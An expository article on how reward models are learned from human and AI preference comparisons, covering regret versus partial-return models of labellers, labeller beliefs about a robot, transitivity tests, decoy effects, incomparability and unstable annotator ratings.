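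| Size of the discount | What chance of two deliveries, with none otherwise, is as good as one for certain? | Yes |

Comparisons without gambles are enough to show that the owner of the matching parcels violates memorylessness at the depot. She prefers both parcels to the first alone, but is indifferent between the second alone and none, so whether she wants the second parcel depends on what happened to the first. Other violations appear only when the comparisons include gambles. For example, an owner might rank risk-free continuations in the same order after any beginning, but accept less risk on the second trip if the robot crashed on the first.

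The fish example shows why good predictions of ordinary comparisons don't establish that utility is additive. If each sunny stretch has a reward of −1 and each shady one 0, the returns for no, one and two sunny stretches are 0, −1 and −2. These rank the runs in the same order as their utilities of 1, ½ and ¼, so an additive reward model could predict all the owner's choices between runs with no uncertainty. But suppose the choice is between a road with exactly one sunny stretch and a road with a 40% chance of no sun and a 60% chance of two sunny stretches. The average return is −1 for the first and −1.2 for the second, so the program picks the first. The owner prefers the second, because her average utility is 0.5 for the first and 0.55 for the second. They disagree because the returns are logarithms of her utilities, and taking logarithms preserves order but not averages. Choice frequencies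 could reveal the difference, but only with the assumptions about noise that any inference from frequencies needs.

These questions become impractical for long runs. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, a study of how people judge unfinished behaviour, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) observe that nobody can take in an infinite trajectory, let alone a probability distribution over several, and they assume that some reward represents the person's preferences. A developer with short, complete runs can ask the questions instead of making this assumption. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that, if additivity holds, preferences over lotteries from a single starting state determine the preferences over everything reachable from it, so a labeller never has to imagine a run that begins halfway through. She also doesn't have to answer a question about every pair of steps. It makes sense to start with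 events that might complete, spoil or replace one another, like the parcels and the fish.

Even a complete run can be ambiguous because, as Pitis points out, a trajectory shows what happened but not what could have happened. If the robot misses a forklift by an inch and arrives quickly, one labeller may judge the delivery and another the driving. A developer who wants utilities for outcomes should ask labellers to judge the delivery, because the average over the policy's trajectories already includes the runs in which the robot hits the forklift. If labellers also mark down near misses, the reward counts the same risk twice.

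## Comparing segments of behaviour

Labellers usually compare two segments of a few steps each rather than a robot's whole runs, because short segments are quick to judge and help to narrow down which steps were good or bad. But a segment ends before the labeller can see how the run turns out. She may judge it by what the robot gained or lost during the segment, the position it ended up in, or how well it drove, and the analyst learns only which segment she chose. To learn a reward from that choice, the analyst has to assume which criterion she used.

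### Four readings of the same answer

Let ξ be a segment that passes through states s₀ to s_T, with action a_t at step t, and let R(ξ) be the sum of its rewards r(s_t, a_t). V*(s) is the highest average return that any policy can achieve from state s. Q*(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. All four readings use the Bradley–Terry formula, so the labeller picks ξ over ξ′ with probability σ(S(ξ) − S(ξ′)), but they score the segment differently:

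- Partial return: S(ξ) = R(ξ).
- Change in expected return: S(ξ) = R(ξ) + V*(s_T) − V*(s₀).
- Regret: S(ξ) = −Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)].
- Bootstrapped return: S(ξ) = R(ξ) + V(s_T), where V(s_T) is the future return that the labeller herself expects from the state in which the segment ends.

Partial return is the standard assumption, which Paul Christiano and co-authors popularised in 2017. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed regret instead. Each bracket in the formula measures how far an action falls short of the best one available, so faultless driving has a regret of 0. Marklund and Van Roy proposed bootstrapped return, which allows the labeller's expectations to be wrong.

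If every action has only one possible result, Q*(s_t, a_t) is the reward for the step plus V*(s_{t+1}). The intermediate values then cancel, and regret is the change in expected return with its sign reversed. The two can differ when an action has more than one possible result. If the robot cuts through the loading bay and happens to hit nothing, its expected return rises, but its regret is the same as if it had crashed.

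The readings disagree in the following example. A robot stands at a fork, where a strip of gravel leads to the customer's door and a strip of tarmac ends at a lay-by. Each trip across the gravel has a reward of −2, each trip along the tarmac has a reward of −1, and handing over the parcel has a reward of 10 and ends the run. The best possible return is therefore 8 from the fork, 10 from just outside the door and 7 from the lay-by. In one segment the robot crosses the gravel to the door, and in the other it drives along the tarmac to the lay-by.

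| Reading | Gravel | Tarmac | Owner's likelier choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −1 | Tarmac, 73% |
| Change in expected return | 0 | −2 | Gravel, 88% |
| Regret, with its sign reversed | 0 | −2 | Gravel, 88% |
| Bootstrapped return, owner knows the yard | 8 | 6 | Gravel, 88% |
| Bootstrapped return, owner imagines another door at the lay-by | 8 | 9 | Tarmac, 73% |

Suppose the owner judges by regret and picks Gravel 88% of the time. An analyst who assumes partial return will conclude that a trip over gravel is worth 2 more than a trip over tarmac, when it is worth 1 less. With those rewards, the robot would choose gravel in another yard where both surfaces lead to the door. An analyst who assumes regret will look for rewards that make the tarmac move 2 worse than the best move. The true rewards fit, but so would others, because the difference of 2 is just the reward lost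 by driving to the lay-by and back.

If the owner judges by partial return instead, she picks Tarmac 73% of the time, and the analyst who assumes partial return correctly infers the difference between the surfaces. The analyst who assumes regret can explain why driving to a dead end was the better move only by inferring that there is something valuable at the lay-by.

If two segments start in the same state and finish in the same state, the values at their ends cancel in S(ξ) − S(ξ′). The end values also cancel for complete runs from the same starting state, even if they finish in different states, because the remaining value after a run is over is 0. In both cases, all four readings predict the same choices if the dynamics are deterministic, but regret can differ from the other three if the dynamics are random, because it excludes the effect of luck.

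### How people judged segments of a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested partial return against regret with a game in which a van drives around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep loses $50, and either ends the run. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Some squares hold a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that costs $1. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk learned the rules by playing, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate every segment's partial return and regret and see which predicted people's choices better.

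The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 participants for doing badly on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 preferences. On held-out choices, the average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual choice) was 0.620 for partial return and 0.573 for regret, compared with 0.693 for a coin toss. Partial return therefore typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 54%, and regret about 56%. Regret's advantage is small, and its size depends on the pairs people saw, since the researchers had deliberately included many on which the two readings make opposite predictions.

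A second analysis, which is more convincing, found that among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more. Knox and colleagues then fitted a weight for each term to the data. With the weight on partial return scaled to 1, the weights were 0.94 on the value of the final state and −0.53 on the value of the starting state, and the loss fell to 0.548.

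Those weights are not both 0, as partial return would require, so the participants were clearly considering more than the rewards inside the segment. Regret would require weights of 1 and −1, and bootstrapped return with accurate expectations would require 1 and 0. The fitted weight on the starting state is about halfway between −1 and 0, so the weights hardly favour either model. The game also had no random outcomes, so it could not distinguish regret from change in expected return.

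The researchers then learned rewards from the same preferences. With several hundred preferences or more, both the partial return and regret readings produced nearly optimal drivers. With roughly 20 to 90, the regret reading did so more often. However, partial return needed help to perform this well. On the first batch of 1,437 preferences, it led to a score of −12.7, while regret led to 0.999, on a scale where 0 is a random driver and 1 is the best possible.

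The cause was a constant in the reward that could not be inferred from the comparisons. Adding the same amount to the reward for every move changes the totals of two equal-length segments equally, so the choice probabilities stay the same. But it affects whether the van should finish quickly or keep driving forever. The researchers solved this by adding pairs in which a segment ended early and by fixing the reward after the end of a run at 0.

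### What labellers expect to happen next

Regret and change in expected return both use V*, which assumes that the labeller knows the environment and pictures the best possible continuation. If the owner wrongly imagines a second door at the lay-by, an analyst who assumes that she is well informed will attribute her choice to a reward at the lay-by and train the robot to go there.

Marklund and Van Roy avoid this by fitting two functions to the choices, a reward r and the labeller's expectation V. The data can distinguish them because r applies whenever the robot passes through a place, while V applies only where a segment ends. If the lay-by itself were rewarding, the owner would also like a segment in which the robot drives there and back, but she will see no point in the return trip if she only expects a door there.

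They support the method with a theorem, which assumes that some reward represents the labeller's preferences between lotteries over endless trajectories, and that she ranks segments in the same order as the lotteries over futures that she imagines following them. Under these assumptions, some pair of r and V reproduces her choices between segments. In any such pair, r represents her preferences between the lotteries, even if she was wrong about the environment. The main restriction is that, in the future she imagines, the starting point must not affect how often the robot visits each state in the long run. This excludes permanent damage, so the theorem covers a crash that destroys the robot only if she also imagines somebody replacing it.

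Labellers can also be wrong about the robot's ability. A narrow road along a cliff may be the best route for a perfect driver but a terrible one for a driver who occasionally swerves. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace the optimal policy in the regret formula with the policy the labeller believes the robot will follow. For single-step comparisons without noise, and a policy that obeys every label, they prove that if the labeller misjudges the long-run value of one action by δ, the trained policy's return falls by at most δ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this bound is 100 times the misjudgement, so the guarantee is rather weak.

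They measured the effect in a simulated 7 × 7 grid with cliffs, varying how often the agent moved at random and how often the labeller believed it did. When the agent never moved at random, its average return was 7.92 with a labeller who knew this and 1.71 with one who thought that 30% of its moves were random. When half its moves were random, its average return was −7.36 with a labeller who knew this and −8.45 with one who thought none were. Underrating a capable agent therefore lowered the return more here than overrating a less capable one. Accurate beliefs did not always give the best result, since an agent with 10% random moves averaged 3.11 with a labeller who thought it made none and 1.47 with one who knew the truth.

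To find out whether such beliefs affect real people, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants to help improve a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos. The car drove legally in every video, but in each pair it drove faster in one and left more room for error in the other. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group.

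The groups differed overall (p = 0.033), and people who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). If we draw one person at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the one who saw the crash is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so we can't tell from the experiment which video had the effect. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

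A crash video might make people more nervous about driving, whatever they think of this car. Dandekar and colleagues address this by asking participants which skills the car still needed and having GPT-4 rate how safe the replies made it sound. Replies from participants who had seen the crash got lower ratings. This makes it plausible that the video changed their beliefs about the car, but people who had just watched it crash would mention safety even if the video had only made them more nervous about driving. A firmer test would show participants a crash by a different car.

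### Regret in training language models

Labels for a language model's intermediate reasoning have a similar ambiguity. Some automatic labelling methods rate a step by how often continuations from it reach the right answer. This rating estimates future success and depends on which model writes the continuations, so it is a mistake to treat it as a reward for the step alone.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, make this argument and propose a training method called RePO. If q is the problem with the reasoning so far, o is the next step and μ is the model that produced the text, they define the regret of that step as

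V*(q) − Q^μ(q, o).

The first term is the best value achievable from q. The second is the value of taking step o and letting μ carry on, so a sound step still incurs regret if μ is likely to blunder later. When training includes a divergence penalty with price β, they show that the negative of this regret equals

β · [log(π*(o|q)/π_ref(o|q)) − D],

where π* is the best policy, π_ref is the starting model, and D measures how far μ's later steps depart from those of π*. If μ is already the best policy, D is 0 and what remains is the log-ratio that DPO uses. RePO therefore amounts to DPO with a correction for who was writing.

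Kim and colleagues report consistent gains on mathematical reasoning benchmarks and on human preference data. These gains support the training method more than the psychology behind it, because a new objective can improve a model even if it doesn't describe how people judge. Asking people to compare identical steps followed by different continuations would test the psychology more directly.

Developers of ordinary chat models usually learn scores for single replies, then train the model as if nothing later in the conversation counted. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out in a follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), that this otherwise odd method makes sense if labellers judge by regret. The score for a reply then already includes its effect on the rest of the conversation, so the model can choose the reply with the highest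 score.

### Adding up the wrong score

If labellers judge by regret but the analyst assumes partial return, the fitted score can still predict the labels as well as the correct model would, because both formulas add up one number per step. But each number then estimates the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), rather than a reward.

Adding up advantages does little harm if they are exact. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so a policy gets the highest total only by always choosing a best action. Knox and colleagues prove that the optimal policies stay the same and that the discount no longer affects which policies are optimal. Suboptimal policies also keep their order if the starting point and the discount are the same, because a policy's average total advantage is its average return minus the best possible average return.

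Comparisons of equally long segments also leave a constant undetermined here. The robot at the fork has five possible moves. The advantage is 0 for crossing the gravel to the door, for delivering the parcel and for returning from the lay-by. It is −2 for driving to the lay-by and −4 for driving back from the door. If the developer centres these scores on zero, she adds 1.2 to each. A trip to the lay-by and back then totals −0.8 + 1.2 = 0.4, and the robot can repeat it for ever, while crossing the gravel and delivering the parcel totals 2.4 and can happen only once. A program that maximises the undiscounted sum will therefore never deliver the parcel, even though its scores correctly predict all the owner's comparisons.

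Knox and colleagues trace the problem to states where the best action's estimated advantage is not 0, and find that the damage depends on the highest total available from a loop like this one. A robot that takes the highest-scoring action in each state avoids the problem, because adding the same constant to every action's score doesn't change which one is highest. This works if the labeller imagined ideal driving after the segment. If she imagined a clumsy robot, the highest-scoring action is the best one for a robot that will stay clumsy.

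Regret scores also depend on the probabilities of the outcomes. For the cautious owner, the shortcut through the loading bay had an average utility of 0.9, against 0.95 for Slow, so taking it has a regret of 0.05 however the run turns out. If new mirrors cut the crash rate from 10% to 1%, the shortcut averages 0.99 and becomes the better choice, but the old score still rates it 0.05 worse than Slow. A developer who had learned utilities for the three outcomes could recalculate the averages with the new crash rate.

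Regret labels, however, can contain the information about risk that ordinary comparisons lack. If the owner marks down a run through the loading bay even though it ended in Fast, she is rejecting a lottery with a 10% chance of Crash, which implies that u(Slow) is above 0.9. Knox and colleagues use a similar example in their 2022 paper, in which a risky action is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10, and a safe action gives 0. If the answers contain no noise, only people who judge the decision rather than its outcome reveal whether the prize is above 10.

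Knox and colleagues conclude that regret labels can identify a cardinal utility function. But a single label gives only a bound on utility, so the developer would need labels for several gambles with different odds, as in the standard gamble. She would also need to know what odds the labeller had in mind. If the owner thought the loading bay was safe 99% of the time, she might approve of the shortcut even if her u(Slow) were 0.95, and an analyst who assumed a 10% crash rate would wrongly conclude that u(Slow) was below 0.9.

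### Asking a clearer question

The most reliable remedy is to compare complete runs from the same starting state. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses preferences between whole trajectories for this reason. However, each answer takes longer and gives less information about which step was responsible. Labellers may also still disagree about whether to judge the outcome, including luck, or the quality of the driving, unless the instructions specify which.

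Knox and colleagues tested segments of 1 to 20 steps in simulations where the labels followed partial return. Longer segments made the learned rewards clearly better when the labels had no noise, and somewhat better when they did. At 20 steps without noise, partial return did about as well as regret. But people, unlike simulated labellers, can lose concentration, so the best length for them may be shorter.

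A developer can also keep short segments and match their starting and final states, which removes the disagreement between partial return and bootstrapped return. But she can't learn from such pairs which final states are better, so she will need other pairs too. If runs can vary in length, these must include some in which one segment ends early. Fixing the reward after the end at 0 then settles the constant, but this means assuming that the time afterwards has no value. That assumption is wrong for a robot that can start another delivery when it finishes early.

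Instructions can specify what labellers should imagine happening after the segment, for example that the robot will carry on driving as it does in a set of sample clips. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about known limitations and showing them the current policy at intervals during training. Clips are easy to generate, but the developer has to sample them fairly, because leaving out crashes would bias the labels. Once the robot improves, earlier labels may rest on outdated beliefs about it, so it makes sense to record which version each labeller had seen.

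Fitting a richer choice model requires less from the labellers but more computation. The regret model needs V* for every reward function tried during learning, which in principle means solving the task again each time. Knox and colleagues approximated V* from a stored collection of policies, but learning was still slower than with partial return. Bootstrapped return avoids solving the task but requires estimating a second function.

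Before paying for either, a developer can include a few dozen pairs for which the readings predict different preferences. Comparing Gravel with Tarmac would distinguish partial return from regret. To distinguish regret from change in expected return, the developer can show the same decision once with a lucky result and once with an unlucky one. A labeller who judges by regret should be indifferent between them.

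## Checking choices for cycles, incomparability and context

If a labeller prefers segment A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores can describe her choices, whatever her criterion, because A would need a higher score than itself. Such a cycle violates transitivity, which even an ordinal utility requires. But people don't always answer consistently, so a cycle in the records may come from a single careless answer. To test whether any scale fits a labeller's choices, an analyst first has to restate transitivity as a condition on the probabilities of those choices.

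### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Take any three options, and name them so that the labeller picks A over B and B over C at least half the time.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires that she also picks A over C at least half the time.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) to be at least as large as both P(A over B) and P(B over C).

The Bradley–Terry model implies both. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then s(A) − s(B) and s(B) − s(C) are both at least 0. Their sum is s(A) − s(C), so this difference is at least as large as either of them. Because the link function is increasing, A beats C with a probability at least as high as either of the other two. The same argument works for any increasing link function that equals ½ at 0, including the normal and Cauchy curves as well as the logistic one. If a labeller's choice probabilities violate strong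 stochastic transitivity, none of these models can describe them.

The weak condition is enough for some purposes, such as picking the best of several answers. A labeller who picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, but A over C only 60% of the time, still has a majority ranking. But no link function can turn her frequencies into distances on a single scale.

### What a count of cycles measures

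Counting cycles doesn't reliably test transitivity, because random variation in choices can produce cycles even when a single scale describes the labeller perfectly. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is true, and a labeller picks A over B with probability 0.6 and B over C with probability 0.6. The odds of each choice are 1.5, which multiply to 2.25, so she picks A over C with probability 0.69. Now collect one label for each pair. The labels form a cycle if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.31, or about 0.11. They also form a cycle if all three results are reversed, which has probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.69, again about 0.11. So about 22% of such triples contain a cycle.

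| A over B, and B over C | A over C | Triples with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 69% | 22% |
| 75% | 90% | 11% |
| 90% | 99% | 2% |

Under this model, the cycle rate depends mostly on how close the options are in quality. A data set of nearly equal answers will contain many more cycles than one that pairs good answers with terrible ones.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, show that the cycle count is a poor measure even without noise. Suppose someone compares 102 objects, numbered 0 to 101, and prefers the higher number in every pair but one. Her choices contain one cycle if she prefers 0 to 2, but 100 if she instead prefers 0 to 101. In both cases, reversing that single choice would make her transitive.

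A high count doesn't prove that anyone has cyclic preferences, either. In another of their examples, a student's adviser chooses between three meeting places and always takes the one nearest to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her order is A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays. Over many weeks she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. If we took one label per pair, each from a randomly chosen day, a third of the triples would contain a cycle, more than coin tosses would give. Yet on any particular day her preferences are transitive. (Pooling labels from different people can produce cycles in the same way.)

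### A test with repeated pairs

A sound test asks one labeller about the same pairs many times, works out how many violations a single scale would produce by chance, and checks whether there are more. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, describe a version that doesn't require choosing a link function. They designed it for language models, but it suits any labeller who can answer enough questions:

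1. Have the labeller compare every pair of options repeatedly, with each option shown first half the time. For a person, put other questions in between so that she doesn't just repeat a remembered answer.
2. Rank the options by their average win rate against all the others, called the Borda count.
3. For every three options in that order, see how far the win rate for the outer pair falls short of the larger of the other two. If A beats B and B beats C 60% of the time but A beats C only 52% of the time, the shortfall is 0.08. Where there is no shortfall, count 0. Then take the average over all triples.
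4. Fit the null model, a curve that predicts each win rate from the gap between two Borda counts. The curve may have any shape as long as it never decreases and gives ½ for a gap of 0.
5. Simulate the whole data set 1,000 times from this curve, with the same number of comparisons per pair, and calculate the average shortfall each time. If fewer than 5% of the simulations produce one as large as the labeller's, reject the single scale.

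Borda counts only approximate the underlying scores, and the approximation is best when the scores aren't too spread out. An analyst can check the test by running it on artificial labels generated from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. The test should reject the model about 5% of the time. She should also report the size of the excess, since even a trivial excess becomes statistically significant with enough data. The main difficulty in testing a person is the time it takes. Six options make 15 pairs, so repeating each pair 20 times takes 300 judgements.

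A rejection leaves open whether the labeller's preferences are cyclic or, like the adviser's, transitive but changeable. Regenwetter and colleagues separate these with the triangle inequality, which must hold for every three options:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Whenever a transitive person's current order puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C. If she ranks A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time, both rankings must hold together at least 80% of the time, so she must pick A over C at least that often. In general, the rate for A over B plus the rate for B over C, minus the rate for A over C, can't exceed 1. The adviser passes this test because ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ is exactly 1. A person with rates of 90%, 90% and 70% fails with a total of 1.1, so no mixture of transitive orders can account for those choices, although they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

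If preferences vary with something recordable, such as the day or the purpose of a question, adding it to the data may give developers a separate scale for each situation. This won't work if preferences remain cyclic within each situation, because no scale can represent a cycle.

### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence for cyclic preferences comes from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He looked for people who ignore small differences on the attribute that matters most to them. For example, a labeller might care mainly about accuracy but go by style when two answers seem about equally accurate. Answer A has the best style and the worst accuracy, C has the worst style and the best accuracy, and B is in between on both. She picks A over B and B over C on style, because the differences in accuracy are small. But A and C differ enough in accuracy that she picks C over A,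 which completes the cycle. Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder.

Tversky tested the prediction with five gambles. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00, and each later gamble added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, down to an 11/24 chance of $4.00 for gamble e. Participants saw the chances as black sectors on a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices already leaned towards the predicted pattern. Each of them then compared every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. One participant chose the higher prize 75–85% of the time between neighbouring gambles, but chose a over e only 15% of the time.

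Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them to a statistically significant degree. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it. Because he had screened the participants, the result is weak evidence of how common such patterns are, but he wanted to know only whether he could produce them reliably. The patterns also depended on the spacing of the gambles. Among 36 other students, 13 met his screening criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when he doubled the steps in probability and eight when he made the steps in prize smaller.

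Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed these data and data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They tested the triangle inequalities instead of weak stochastic transitivity, and found violations only about as often as a 5% test produces false alarms. They conclude that most data sets designed to reveal intransitive preferences are consistent with transitive preferences that vary.

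This weakens Tversky's case a good deal, but passing the test doesn't establish transitivity. For the participant who chose a over e 15% of the time, the left-hand side of the inequality reaches 1.15 in the worst triples, which is 0.15 above the limit. With 20 choices per pair, the standard error is about 0.16, so an excess of that size in one triple could easily be chance. Several of this participant's triples exceed the limit, though, and only a joint test or many more repetitions could show whether that is chance too.

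Researchers also disagree about how preferences vary. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, objected that Tversky's analysis did not allow participants to have different true orders. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, also disagrees with Regenwetter and colleagues. They assume that a person draws a new order for every choice, whereas he and Gutierrez assume that a person keeps the same true preferences throughout a block of questions and sometimes answers wrongly. On Birnbaum's assumption, someone who errs on a pair 10% of the time and is asked about it twice in a session gives two different answers in 18% of sessions. The analyst can therefore work out the error rate from how often the two answers differ, and then how many cycles errors alone would cause.

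Some experiments have produced cycles that are harder to explain away. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a paradox of probability. Suppose lottery A pays $2, $4 or $9, lottery B pays $1, $6 or $8, and lottery C pays $3, $5 or $7. Each lottery's prizes are equally likely and average $5. A pays more than B five times in nine, as does B compared with C, and C compared with A. Somebody who always takes the lottery likelier to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna found that cycles can be the most common pattern with lotteries like these, even after they considered transitive explanations that allow for randomness.

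*Risky decision making* (2016) relates these disagreements to how people compare options. If people give each option its own value and compare the values, their choices are transitive apart from errors. If they compare the options feature by feature, their choices can form cycles. The question remains open, and *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) compares accounts in which people trade features off against each other with accounts in which they don't. It seems reasonable to expect few cycles where one answer is plainly better, and to look for them where labellers trade a slight loss on an important quality for a visible gain on another.

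### Choosing, pricing and decoys

Choices can be transitive and still disagree with other expressions of preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recall preference reversal, in which people choose A over B but rate B higher. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported the effect in 1971. In the classic case, one bet offers a good chance of a modest prize and the other a small chance of a large one. Many people choose the first bet but put a higher price on the second.

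If we take both answers at face value, they form a cycle. Suppose the robot's owner chooses the likelier bet but says it is worth $4 to her and the long shot is worth $6. She then prefers the likelier bet to the long shot, finds the long shot as good as $6, prefers $6 to $4, and finds $4 as good as the likelier bet. An analyst who had only her choices would find no inconsistency, and neither would one who had only her prices, but the two analysts would rank the bets in opposite orders.

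A developer should therefore ask both kinds of question about some of the same options before treating the scores as a measure of preference. Whitfill and Slocum did something similar with payments and choices between whole models.

A choice can also depend on which other options are offered. Suppose the owner is equally likely to choose a quick route or a careful one. The developer then adds a third route that is as risky as the quick one but slower. The owner almost never takes this third route, which psychologists call a decoy, but it makes the quick route look better, and she now chooses the quick route 60% of the time.

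Varying preferences can't explain this, whether they follow Gul and Pesendorfer's random expected utility or any other mixture of transitive orders. In any order where the quick route is the best of the three, it also beats the careful route, so adding a third option can never raise the quick route's share. Butler and Pogrebna also found systematic inconsistencies between choices from smaller and larger sets of lotteries.

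Decoys matter most when a labeller ranks several answers at once and the developer breaks her ranking into pairs. A bad answer in the set may change how she orders two good ones. The developer can check for this by showing some pairs both alone and next to a third answer.

### Indifference and having no ranking

A labeller may hesitate between two answers because she finds them equally good or because she can't rank them. If she can't rank them, her preferences violate completeness. Slightly improving one answer can help distinguish the two cases. Suppose A is a blunt medical answer, B is a gentle one, and A+ is A with a clumsy sentence fixed. If she is indifferent between A and B, she should prefer A+ to B. If she can't weigh bluntness against gentleness, she will prefer A+ to A but still be unable to rank A+ against B.

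Forced choice hides the difference between indifference and incomparability. An indifferent labeller who must pick splits her answers about evenly, so the options correctly get equal scores. A labeller with no ranking may also split evenly, and then she is likely to violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose she picks A+ over A 95% of the time but splits evenly when comparing either with B. If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives scores of 0.66 to A+, 0 to B and −0.66 to A. It predicts that she will pick A+ over A only 79% of the time, which understates her preference, and A+ over B 66% of the time, although she has no preference between them.

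*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets labellers give four answers: A is better, B is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Developers often discard pairs that labellers can't rank, but Drago and colleagues argue that these pairs show where two objectives conflict. Discarding them can leave mostly pairs in which one option is better in every respect, and these can't show how a person trades off the objectives.

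Their model gives each trajectory a separate utility for each objective. Write δ for the list of differences between two trajectories, with one entry per objective. The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of a number:

- A is better: half the sum of the differences.
- B is better: minus half that sum.
- Equally good: a constant α.
- Incomparable: γ√d · std(δ) + β, where d is the number of objectives, std is the standard deviation, and γ and β are constants.

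When the two objectives are speed and safety, with γ = α = 1 and β = 0, the model predicts that a route leading by 3 on both will be judged better 84% of the time. If the route leads by 3 on speed but trails by 3 on safety, the model predicts "incomparable" 94% of the time. If the routes match on both, the most likely answer is "equally good", at 48%.

The extra answers make fitting harder. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with these sensible properties has a loss that is convex in the differences for all four answers. This is because, as one option gains speed and loses safety, the most likely answer has to go from "incomparable" to "equally good" and back to "incomparable". The fitting program may therefore stop at a solution that isn't the best. The developer also has to know how many objectives there are. And a labeller may say "incomparable" because the question was unclear,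 which the model would wrongly count as a conflict between objectives.

Expected utility theory doesn't need completeness if it uses several utility functions. A person then prefers one lottery to another only when the first has higher expected utility under all her functions. Suppose the owner can't decide whether Slow is worth 0.85 or 0.95, with Fast at 1 and Crash at 0. She can't rank Slow against the shortcut with 10% crashes, which has an expected utility of 0.9. But she would take a shortcut with 3% crashes and refuse one with 20% crashes, since each of those compares the same way with Slow under both functions. A single learned score would also rank Slow against the shortcut with 10% crashes, even though she can't.

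### Labels without a settled preference

Some labels may not record a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether annotators have stable preferences before combining them. Political scientists have long known that people give answers, called non-attitudes, to survey questions on which they have no opinion. People may also construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

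Ghafouri and colleagues examined two data sets of ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, annotators scored 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges, and for 20% of pairs the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful prompts are. They gave 281 pairs of ratings to prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of pairs.

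These figures show that repeated ratings can be very unstable, but the explanations are less certain. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in PRISM where the same person had given an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart, and called 25 of them (57%) non-attitudes. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the percentage doesn't apply to all labels. They also decided what counted as a non-attitude partly by whether the content gave any basis for a preference, which helps explain why generic greetings fell into that group. The annotators rated items one at a time, and people may be more consistent when they compare two answers side by side.

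In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness. That may be right, but someone who rates most prompts close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which would also link inconsistency with lower ratings.

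Random labels also distort the distances between scores. Suppose 30% of the cautious owner's answers are coin tosses and the rest follow her usual frequencies. Her rate of choosing Fast over Slow falls from 73.1% to 66%, and her rate of choosing Slow over Crash falls from 98.2% to 84%. The logistic fit then puts Slow 0.71 of the way from Crash to Fast instead of 0.80, so the route with 21% crashes looks better than Slow. More labels of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. Repeating questions would help the developer estimate the share of random answers and allow for it.

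### AI labellers

Many developers now use language models instead of people to compare answers. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested three such judges for cycles in *LFQA-HP-1M*, which presents a data set of 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. Each judge compared every pair three times at its least random setting, and the majority verdict counted. The rate of cycles was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, none of which is among the strongest models today.

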